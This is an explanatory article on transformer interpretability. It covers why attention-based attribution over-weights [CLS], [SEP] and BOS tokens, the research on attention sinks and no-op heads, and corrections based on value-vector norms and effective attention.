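# Why attribution methods over-weight special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP] in transformers

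## Special tokens, transformer layers and attribution scores

Attribution methods explain a language model's output by scoring how much each piece of the input contributed to it. Someone who wants to know why a model classed a film review as positive can shade the text by these scores and look at the darkest words. In transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, the darkest shading often falls on a marker that the software adds before or after the text. In most of the film-review examples in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), a popular method called attention rollout mainly highlights one such marker, the separator [SEP]. Newer models show the pattern too. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) includes rollout maps for six models, among them Qwen2, Gemma2 and Llama 3.2, and the weight is so concentrated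 on a few unimportant tokens that maps of different sentences are hard to tell apart.

A high attribution score for a special token can be correct, since the model may well use that token. Whether the score is too high depends on what the token does inside the network and what the score is meant to measure.

### Tokens and markers

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. BERT, the Google model used in most of the early work on this problem, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector and adds two more, one for the token's position and one for the segment of text it belongs to. The tokenizer also inserts special tokens, which mark the structure of the input and don't represent words.

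[CLS] is the first token in every BERT input. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used it to represent the whole sequence. A classifier uses only the final-layer vector at the [CLS] position, so the other tokens can affect the prediction only through information that reaches that position in the transformer layers. [CLS] is therefore both an input token, whose starting vector is the same for every text, and the position where the model gathers the information used for the prediction. A large attribution score for [CLS] can reflect either role, and a heatmap does not show which. The gathering role also depends on training. Devlin and colleagues warn that the final [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a particular task.

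[SEP] marks the end of a segment. In a question-answering input, it appears between the question and the passage and again at the end. A single-sentence input also ends with [SEP], but a sentiment classifier does not use the token's final vector, so [SEP] can affect the prediction only through attention from other positions. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology* and judged that the functions of special tokens were not yet well understood.

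The beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, is used in decoder language models, which generate text one token at a time. Each position in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier positions. BOS comes first, so its vectors are the same whatever text follows, and it cannot collect information from that text as [CLS] does. The model instead predicts the next token from the last position. LLaMA and Mistral models prepend a BOS token and some other models do not, but *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) documents heavy attention to the first position in both cases. This pattern is called an attention sink.

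### One encoder layer

BERT is a stack of encoder layers, twelve in the base version, and all have the same structure. Write $x_j$ for the vector of token $j$ as it enters a layer. The layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Head $h$ turns each $x_j$ into a query $q_j^h$, a key $k_j^h$ and a value vector $v_j^h$, and compares queries with keys to get the attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij}^h = \frac{\exp(q_i^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i^h \cdot k_l^h / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

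Here $\alpha_{ij}^h$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, and $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head. Each position's shares add up to 1.

The value vector is $v_j^h = x_j W_V^h + b_V^h$. Its second part, the value bias, is the first of the layer's bias terms: constant vectors that the model learned in training and adds to every text alike. The head sums the value vectors, each scaled by its attention weight. An output projection $W_O^h$ then maps the result back to the model's full width, and the layer adds an output bias $b_O$:

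$$z_i = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h \,(x_j W_V^h + b_V^h)\, W_O^h + b_O$$

The attention weights add up to 1, so the value bias contributes the same vector however the attention is distributed. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines it with the output bias into a single attention bias, $b_{Att} = \sum_h b_V^h W_O^h + b_O$.

Next comes the residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to what attention produced. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean $m$ of the resulting vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, rescales each entry by a learned factor $\gamma_1$ and adds the normalisation bias $\beta_1$:

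$$\tilde{z}_i = \frac{(x_i + z_i) - m}{s} \odot \gamma_1 + \beta_1$$

A feed-forward network processes each position separately. It has two matrices with a non-linear function $f$ between them, and a bias for each matrix:

$$u_i = f(\tilde{z}_i W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

A second residual connection adds $\tilde{z}_i$ to $u_i$, and a second normalisation, with its own bias $\beta_2$, gives the vector that enters the next layer.

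After the last layer the classification head takes over. In the form that Modarressi and colleagues analyse, it consists of a "pooler" and a final classifier, with one bias each:

$$y = g(x_{\mathrm{[CLS]}} W_{pool} + b_{pool})\, W_{cls} + b_{cls}$$

The entries of $y$ are the scores of the classes, here positive and negative, before the model converts them to probabilities. (Devlin and colleagues write the classifier as a single matrix without a bias, so the two descriptions do not quite match.)

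Each layer has six bias vectors, counting the value biases of all heads as one: value, output, two in the feed-forward network and two in the normalisations. With twelve layers and the classification head, BERT-base adds 74 vectors that come from no input token before it reaches a prediction. Queries and keys also have biases, but these only shift the attention weights and add no vector. An attribution method has to leave the 74 vectors out or divide them among the tokens, and the choice can change the score of [SEP]. The problem is smaller in many newer models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that Llama, PaLM and OLMo omit most of these bias terms.

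### Attribution scores

An attribution score is a number that represents an input token's contribution to one particular output, such as the score for the class "positive". Attribution methods fall into five families according to which part of the computation they use.

- Attention-based methods use the attention weights alone, either the weights from [CLS] in the last layer or, in rollout, the product of the attention matrices of all layers.
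- Vector-based methods write a layer's output as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and score a token by the length of its vector or by what the vector adds to the class score.
- Gradient-based methods ask how fast the class score changes with a token's input vector. Many multiply the gradient by that vector, and integrated gradients averages it along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one.
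- Relevance propagation starts from the class score and passes it backward layer by layer, in proportion to each input's contribution.
- Perturbation methods remove or mask tokens and record how the output moves; LIME and SHAP are the best-known examples.

These families can disagree sharply about the same model and sentence. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT on four sentiment datasets and deleted words from correctly classified texts in order of their attribution scores. Accuracy fell at similar rates when the scores came from two gradient methods and relevance propagation. Scores from a method that traced only attention weights through the layers did little better than deleting words at random.

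### Faithfulness, plausibility and AOPC

Resolving this kind of disagreement requires a standard. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because plausible explanations would accompany correct answers, even though none of the heatmaps would be faithful. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement.

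A heatmap that gives [SEP] a high score looks implausible to a human reader, but it may still be faithful to the model. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared methods on a small BERT variant fine-tuned on SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences. Rollout often favoured [CLS], stopwords and punctuation, while integrated gradients picked out words like "wonderful" and "engaging". Kancharla treats this as evidence that integrated gradients is more faithful, but the criterion was whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction, which is a test of plausibility. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether [CLS] deserved its score. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* removes the special tokens from its own method's heatmaps, which doesn't make them more faithful either.

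Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter, and a claim of that sort is open to testing by erasure. The usual measure is AOPC, short for area over the perturbation curve. In the version of Modarressi and colleagues, one masks the K per cent of tokens with the highest scores and takes the average fall in the probability of the class that the model had predicted:

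$$\mathrm{AOPC}(K) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ p(\hat{y} \mid x_n) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_n^{(K)}) \right]$$

$N$ is the number of texts, $\hat{y}$ the predicted class and $\tilde{x}_n^{(K)}$ the text after masking. A higher value is better, since masking important tokens should weaken the prediction. On SST-2, the paper's own method scored 0.627, averaged over masking rates, against 0.340 for integrated gradients.

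Such numbers can be compared within one model but not between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows why with two linear models of four inputs each, whose correct attributions are known exactly. One model spreads its weight across the inputs (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and the other concentrates it (0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Masking the inputs one at a time in the correct order and averaging the drop in output over the four steps gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Since both explanations are perfect, the difference comes from the models.

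### A short sentence with a dark [SEP]

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) uses the SST-2 sentence "a deep and meaningful film." as one of its examples. BERT correctly classifies the sentence as positive, and the paper's vector-based method, which incorporates most of each encoder layer, emphasizes "meaningful". The table below shows how an attention-based score for the same sentence could differ considerably. Its numbers are invented and describe a single attention head in a middle layer, as seen from the [CLS] position. The last column shows how much removing a token's contribution through this head lowers the probability of "positive".

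| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Length after weighting | Fall in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| a | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| deep | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| and | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| meaningful | 0.12 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| film | 0.06 | 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| . | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| [SEP] | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

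[SEP] has by far the highest attention weight, four times that of "meaningful". However, a head passes on value vectors scaled by these weights, so a token with a large weight still contributes little if its value vector is very short. When the score includes the vector's length, [SEP] drops to the level of [CLS] and "film". This combination of heavy attention and short vectors also occurs in real models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token in decoder models draws very large attention weights although its value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens.

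The length of a contributed vector doesn't measure its effect on the output either. In the table, [CLS], "film" and [SEP] contribute vectors of about the same length, but removing them changes the output by different amounts. Direction also matters, because a vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use, or another vector may cancel it. Measuring the effect requires altering the token's contribution and observing how the output changes.

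Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found a gap between how much attention BERT gives [SEP] and how much effect that attention has. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model, most of them 128 tokens long with two [SEP] tokens each. If attention were spread evenly, the two [SEP] tokens together would get about 1/64 of it. In layers 6 to 10 they got more than half. The researchers also computed gradients to measure how strongly the model's training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight, and from layer 5 on the gradients for [SEP] were very small. This is good evidence that attention overstates the effect of [SEP], but the model was pre-trained BERT predicting masked words, not a sentiment classifier. Gradients also describe only slight changes in attention, whose effect may differ from that of removing the token's contribution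 altogether.

Over-weighting means giving a token a larger score than is justified by its effect on the output, as measured by intervention. In the invented example, [SEP] receives 50 per cent of the attention but accounts for about 2 per cent of the summed falls in probability, while "meaningful" receives 12 per cent and accounts for about 60. Real cases are less clear-cut because the effects of individual tokens need not add up. Edin and colleagues describe a model that responds when either of two inputs is present, so removing one changes nothing but removing both changes the output a great deal. A sentence pair in BERT contains two [SEP] tokens, and if one can stand in for the other, an experiment that alters only one at a time will make both appear to have no effect.

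## Why attention heads send weight to special tokens

### The softmax constraint

In the invented example, [SEP] took half of a head's attention and had almost no effect on the prediction. Softmax, the function that computes the attention weights, helps explain why. It makes every weight positive and makes each position's weights sum to 1, so a head's total attention can't drop when the text contains nothing relevant to it. For example, a head that links direct objects to their verbs has no link to make at the word "the", but it still distributes a full unit of attention and adds the resulting mixture of value vectors to that position.

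An attention head can leave a position's vector almost unchanged by giving nearly all its weight to one token whose value vector is close to zero. The head then adds almost nothing, and the residual connection carries the old vector forward. Researchers call this a "no-op", the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Spreading the weight evenly works less well, because the position then receives the average of all the value vectors, which usually isn't zero. Special tokens make good targets for a no-op because they are in every input, unlike a word such as "film".

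*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model with one attention layer must attend heavily to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) to do one simple task accurately. The input starts with BOS and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding BOS, and at every other position it must output zero. For any small number $\varepsilon$, if the model's worst-case error is low enough, then with probability as close to 1 as one likes, BOS receives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at every position except the trigger.

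The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives an ordinary token a noticeable weight at a position where the output must be zero. The output can stay near zero only if the value matrix shrinks that token's vector to almost nothing. But the model needs the same shrunken vector to compute the average at the trigger, and the information is gone. BOS carries no content that the model needs for the average, so the model can put the weight there instead. Ran-Milo also constructed a solution that places no weight on BOS, using ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at one or more positions.

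*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that no attention sinks formed in decoder models of up to a billion parameters trained with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1.

### No-op or summary in BERT

In 2019, Clark and colleagues suggested the no-op explanation for the heavy attention to [SEP] they had measured in BERT's middle layers. Heads in the early layers also attended heavily to [CLS], and heads in the last layers to periods and commas. These tokens are all reliably available, because BERT's pre-training never masks [CLS] or [SEP], and periods and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the".

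For example, in one layer 8 head, direct objects attend most strongly to their verb 86.8 per cent of the time. Words that aren't nouns, for which the head has no such link to make, mostly attend to [SEP].

A rival explanation is that [SEP] collects a summary of its segment, which other positions then read. If so, a high attribution score for [SEP] could be correct. Clark and colleagues doubted this explanation because a token that gathers a summary should attend broadly over its segment, but more than 90 per cent of the attention from [SEP] went to itself and the other [SEP].

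This argument is weaker if the value vectors of [SEP] are very small, because the remaining tenth of its attention could then supply much of what [SEP] receives. Clark and colleagues found very small gradients for attention to [SEP], which is better evidence because the gradients should have been larger if other positions depended on a summary there.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) examines the few extremely large activations that make transformers hard to run in low-precision arithmetic. In a BERT model fine-tuned on sentence pairs, more than 97 per cent of these outliers in layers 10 and 11 occurred at [SEP], periods and commas. The attention head corresponding to the most affected dimension often gave almost all its attention to these same tokens, whose value vectors were small, so the head's output was small too. In other cases it gave some attention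 to ordinary words and so made a partial update.

One explanation for the outliers is that softmax can approach zero but never reach it. In a text of 128 tokens, a head that gives one token 99 per cent of its attention must score that token about 9.4 higher than the others, assuming the others all score the same. Cutting the remaining 1 per cent by a factor of ten requires a further 2.3. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, and the feed-forward network in the previous layer has to produce very large values because layer normalisation shrinks them.

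If that is right, a head with another way to output zero shouldn't need the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues pre-trained BERT with a clipped softmax:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, every weight below about 0.03 becomes exactly zero. A head can then output nothing by spreading its attention evenly over 128 tokens, at less than 0.01 each. The largest activations fell from about 735 to 20, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 4.49 to 4.41. This experiment supports the no-op hypothesis more strongly than attention maps do, because it changes the supposed cause. However, it measured the outliers, not the attention to [SEP].

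A head can put the same weight on [SEP] whether it is taking information from that token or is idle, so an attention-based attribution score can't distinguish the two cases.

### BERT trained on Java

Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, found a case that fits less easily. They pre-trained BERT-base from scratch on Java code and otherwise followed the set-up of Clark and colleagues. Across heads and layers, average attention to [CLS] and [SEP] ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, compared with 0 to 60 per cent for English. Identifiers, such as the names of classes and variables, received 30 to 45 per cent until layer 11. Separators such as semicolons and braces also received a lot of attention, and the most in the last layer.

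Part of the difference could come from how the scores were calculated. Sharma and Fard divided each token's score by its number of occurrences, which halves the score for [SEP] when an input contains two. That isn't enough to explain the whole difference, and it doesn't change the score for [CLS], which occurs once.

The no-op hypothesis is consistent with this result, since an idle head could attend to any dispensable token, not just [SEP]. Semicolons and braces appear in nearly all Java code and may serve the same purpose that periods and commas seem to serve in the last layers of English BERT. The study didn't test this. It examined only attention weights, which don't show whether a head attends to a brace because the head is idle or because the brace is a useful clue to the program's structure. The hypothesis also becomes harder to refute if any common token can serve this purpose.

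Training is another possible cause. The Java model was trained on about 165,000 code samples, and the original BERT on 3.3 billion tokens of English. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, sinks disappeared from small decoder models trained on too little data. The same paper found that the subject area of the input hardly affects sinks in fully trained decoder models, so code itself is probably not the whole explanation. A single head can still behave very differently depending on the input. Ran-Milo discusses a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many different tokens in code from GitHub but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text, so it seems to be useful mainly for code.

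### Sinks and mixing in decoder models

Decoder models send even more attention to a single token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the largest Llama 3.1 model gives almost 80 per cent of its attention to BOS in a typical prompt. They argue that these attention sinks protect the model from over-mixing. Every attention layer blends the vectors of different tokens, and after many layers, or over a long text, the vectors can become so similar that they no longer carry distinct information.

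Their argument rests on a bound for how strongly the starting vector of token $i$ can influence the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Here $v$ is a token's full vector in the layer, $C$ is a constant, and each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the attention weights of all heads for one step, plus a term for the residual connection. The sum runs over every route information can take from $i$ to $j$. Attention to BOS reduces the weight on these routes, because BOS can't attend to later tokens and so can't pass on information from them. BERT lets tokens attend to later ones, but [SEP] attends so little to ordinary words that it passes on almost no information from them.

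When Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's vectors if they had removed BOS. They also found that the share of Llama 3.1 heads that give BOS more than 80 per cent of their attention on average was 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. Small models that they trained formed practically no sinks with a context of 128 tokens but many with longer contexts.

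The no-op and over-mixing accounts overlap, since an idle head doesn't mix anything. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to a preceding apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS, and they call it an approximate no-op. The trend with model size fits both accounts, because a model with 16,128 heads may have more specialised heads that are idle most of the time. The effect of context length is more specific to over-mixing, but it doesn't apply well to BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues pre-trained their models on sequences of at most 128 tokens, and those with ordinary softmax still developed the outliers that go with idle heads.

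### The BOS token or the first position

BOS is a particular token that also occupies the first position, and either the token or its position could cause the sink. To separate these causes, Barbero and colleagues trained models of 120 million parameters in different ways and tested them with and without BOS. Training sequences usually pack several documents together. Under causal masking, the usual rule for decoders, a token can attend to earlier documents as well as its own. Document masking restricts it to its own document. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first position more than 30 per cent of its attention on average.

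| Masking in training | BOS in training | Test input | Heads with a sink (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | BOS and text | 65.10 | 2.69 |
| Causal | No | Text only | 65.15 | 2.70 |
| Causal | Always first | BOS and text | 90.84 | 2.69 |
| Causal | Always first | Text only | 0.05 | 7.56 |
| Document | No | Text only | 28.23 | 2.67 |
| Document | Before each document | BOS and text | 83.33 | 2.67 |
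| Document | Before each document | Text only | 50.24 | 2.68 |
| Document | Always first | BOS and text | 90.56 | 2.67 |
| Document | Always first | Text only | 0.00 | 7.78 |

(In the first row, the end-of-document marker stood in for BOS.)

Models trained without BOS put the sink on whatever token came first. Models always trained with BOS in first place lost the sink when it was removed, and predicted text very badly. The jump in loss doesn't measure what BOS contributes to a normal prediction, because removing BOS also put an ordinary word in first place, which never happened in these models' training.

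*What Makes Position Zero Special?* argues that averaging the sink rate over all layers hides where the change happens. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing BOS lowers the overall rate from 90.3 to 79.5 per cent, but from the third layer on the rate only falls from 91.5 to 90.9, because the model rebuilds the sink on the new first token within two layers. In Mistral 7B, the rate falls from 87.5 to 1.9 per cent. The paper attributes this to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which stops later positions from attending to the start of the text, so the model learns to rely on the BOS vector rather than the position.

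In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) swapped BOS with the 16th token and measured the sink at both positions. In a separate experiment without BOS, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the first token always does. They report sinks as the percentage of heads that have one.

| Model | BOS moved: sink at 1st | BOS moved: sink at 16th | Forced self-attention: sink at 16th |
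|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.8 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | 43.1 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.8 | 63.8 | 15.1 |

Without any intervention, the 16th position has a sink in fewer than 4 per cent of heads. The first position and the BOS token therefore both contribute to the sink, in proportions that depend on the model. In the two Llama models the first position keeps its sink without BOS, while in Mistral most of the sink moves with BOS.

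Because the first position can attend only to itself, it receives a single undiluted value vector, while most positions receive a weighted average of many value vectors, which evens out their differences. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the effects in Llama 2 7B. The undiluted output varies more than the averages do, which causes a few neurons in an early feed-forward network to produce enormous values in a few dimensions. Later heads then match their queries to this unusual vector, creating the sink. When the researchers amplified the variation at the tenth position, a sink appeared there, but scaling up the whole vector by the same factor did not produce one. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) had already described the same two stages, in which the first attention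 layer marks the first token and a later neuron amplifies it.

GPT-2's sink forms differently. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average attention of 0.563. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left the average at 0.561, but replacing the first position's embedding with the second's cut it to 0.017. The first token still attended only to itself, so self-attention isn't enough to produce the sink in GPT-2. Kiya and colleagues found almost the opposite for rotary position embeddings, which most recent models use to encode word order. Giving the first token's key a random other position hardly changed the sink in four of the five models they tested, and in Mistral the sink became stronger. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures form sinks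 through different circuits. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, also found differences between models. Comparable edits to the hidden vectors shortly before sinks form weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

These first-position circuits don't explain why [SEP] attracts attention. BERT has no causal mask, so every position can attend to others, and [SEP] occurs at a different place in each text. BERT presumably recognises the token itself. Decoder models can also do this, within limits. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted a fixed mask token near the start of every training text, and this token replaced the first token as the attention sink. When the mask token was inserted at about the 16th position or later, the first token remained the sink.

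Ordinary tokens can also become sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which covers 11 model families, describes sinks that appear in the middle layers, where feed-forward networks turn other tokens' vectors towards the main sink's direction. Deleting BOS from a heatmap therefore doesn't remove every sink.

### Where the explanations disagree

Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Ran-Milo proved that sinks are unavoidable for one task under softmax, and Barbero and colleagues argue that they are necessary for learning from long contexts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report suppressing sinks without making language modelling worse. They think sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words, and that the strength of sinks depends mainly on the size of the attention heads and the context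 lengths used in training.

The theorem and the suppression results are compatible, because a model can have a way other than a sink to switch a head off. Gated attention, for example, multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that can be close to zero. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* compares billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens. The standard model had sinks in 54 per cent of its heads and averaged 52.3 per cent on five benchmarks. Gated attention reduced the share of heads with sinks to 0.5 per cent and scored 54.6. A method that strengthened the sinks, raising the share to 71 per cent, also scored 54.6. Performance seems to depend on whether heads can be idle, and a sink is one way to achieve that. The claim about long contexts is harder to judge from these figures, since the benchmarks use short texts.

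The other dispute, which matters more for attribution, is whether the sink carries information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains BERT's [CLS] and [SEP] with the no-op theory, in which they absorb surplus attention. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that sinks encode global information and influence the output. This revives the idea that Clark and colleagues doubted. The vectors of a BOS token in first position are the same for every text, so they can't summarize it, although the amount of attention BOS receives can still vary with the text. [SEP] can attend to the whole input, so it could carry a summary, and attention weights alone can't rule that out.

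## How vector norms correct attention weights

Attention weights alone don't show whether a head contributes much to the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring each weight together with the vector it multiplies.

### From a weight to a vector

Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so the output projection $W_O$ can act on each token's value vector before the head adds them up. For one head:

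$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j W_V + b_V)\Big) W_O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

The head's output is a sum of one vector per token, where token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$. Token $j$'s score is the norm (length) of that vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$. The score is exactly how far the head's output would move if token $j$'s term were removed and the attention weights stayed fixed.

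Suppose an attention head attends to only two tokens, [SEP] with a weight of 0.8 and "meaningful" with a weight of 0.2. Their transformed vectors point the same way but have lengths of 0.1 and 5. [SEP] then contributes a vector of length 0.08 and "meaningful" one of length 1. The output has length 1.08, so [SEP] supplies about 7 per cent of it despite receiving 80 per cent of the attention.

A token's score for a whole layer is the length of the sum of its vectors from all the heads. The vectors are summed before the length is taken because one head may cancel part of what another adds. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the output bias $b_O$.

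### Weights and norms in BERT

The correction matters only if the lengths $\|f(x)\|$ vary. Kobayashi and colleagues ran pre-trained BERT-base on the 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had used, which averaged 122 tokens. On average, the standard deviation of $\|f(x)\|$ within a head was 22 per cent of its mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of this variation comes from the transformation $f$, since layer normalisation leaves the incoming vectors with fairly similar lengths.

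For special tokens the lengths also run against the weights:

| Token | Rank correlation between attention weight and $\|f(x)\|$ |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

(An appendix to the paper gives the second variable as the length after weighting. That is probably a slip, because the weighted length contains the weight as a factor and the two could hardly be unrelated for ordinary tokens.)

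The layer averages show that [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation generally contribute short vectors despite their large attention weights. The rank correlation doesn't measure the size of these contributions. It pools all 144 heads, so it partly reflects differences between heads, as those that attend most to [SEP] tend to shrink its vector most. The no-op hypothesis predicts this pattern. The pattern also counts against the idea that other positions read a summary from [SEP], although a short vector could still matter if later layers were very sensitive to it.

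The shrinking also affects common words. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training data, with the most frequent first, and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and vector length, meaning that rarer words tend to have longer vectors. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06. When they excluded special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for vector length and 0.28 for attention weight, so the pattern also holds among ordinary words. It makes sense for a model to discount words like "the", but this also biases norm-based scores, because a rare word tends to score higher than a common one whether or not it matters to the prediction.

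The same paper tested the norms on a German-to-English translation model, using sentences in which human annotators had marked the corresponding words. Aligning each English word with the German word that had the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8 per cent in the best layer. Using weighted norms instead reduced the error rate to 25.0 per cent, partly because the end-of-sentence token had a high attention weight but a short vector. The test measures agreement with human judgement, so it is closer to testing plausibility than faithfulness.

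Researchers have since found short vectors at heavily attended positions in many other models. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over many steps and whose sinks move from step to step. In one such model, LLaDA, the value vectors of sink tokens had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, in which the first token's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary token's.

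Weighting by length doesn't always lower a sink's rank. If the first token receives 0.9 of the attention and its vector is a fifth of the usual length, it scores 0.18. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1, so none of them can score more than 0.1 if their vectors have the usual length. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first token was the one that most often had the largest weighted length in about 51 per cent of heads in Gemma 7B and about 60 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. Some sinks may not have short vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

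### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, corrected the weights in another way, by removing the part of the attention matrix that cannot affect the output. Let $A$ be a head's matrix of attention weights and $T$ the matrix whose rows are the tokens' transformed vectors, so that the head outputs $AT$. In BERT-base these vectors span at most 64 dimensions, the size of one head. If the text has more than 64 tokens, some rows of $T$ must be combinations of others, and there are patterns of weights that $T$ turns into zero. These patterns form the left null space of $T$. Each row of $A$ splits into a part inside this space and a part at right angles to it:

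$$AT = (A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp})\,T = A^{\perp} T$$

The second part, $A^{\perp}$, is the effective attention.

In the two-token head, both vectors lie on one line, so different pairs of weights can produce the same output. Projection reduces [SEP]'s weight from 0.8 to about 0.004 and raises the other token's from 0.2 to about 0.216, leaving the output, of length 1.08, unchanged. If the vectors did not lie on one line, no nonzero combination of them would sum to zero, and [SEP] would keep its weight of 0.8 however short its vector was.

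Effective attention has a serious weakness for short texts because, up to 64 tokens, it is normally identical to ordinary attention, as Brunner and colleagues confirmed on BERT. "A deep and meaningful film." has eight tokens including [CLS] and [SEP], so effective attention would leave the high weight on [SEP] unchanged, while using vector norms would correct it.

Effective weights can also be negative and needn't add up to 1, so they are hard to interpret as shares of attention. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) changed the projection to preserve the total of 1. The resulting weights can still be negative, although they claim otherwise. For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional vectors of 0, 1 and 2 and attention weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the modified projection returns about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

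Brunner and colleagues also argued from their result that attention weights are not unique, since infinitely many sets of weights yield the same output. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that a head can't produce every such set, because its weights must come from queries and keys of limited size. The objection narrows the claim about uniqueness but doesn't affect effective attention, since $A^{\parallel}T$ is zero either way.

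On the longer Wikipedia passages, the projection removed the peak in attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers and the peak in attention to punctuation in the last layers. In one layer 4 head, the weight on both [CLS] and [SEP] disappeared, and a link between "make" and a distant "them" became visible. Brunner and colleagues cautioned against concluding much from that single example.

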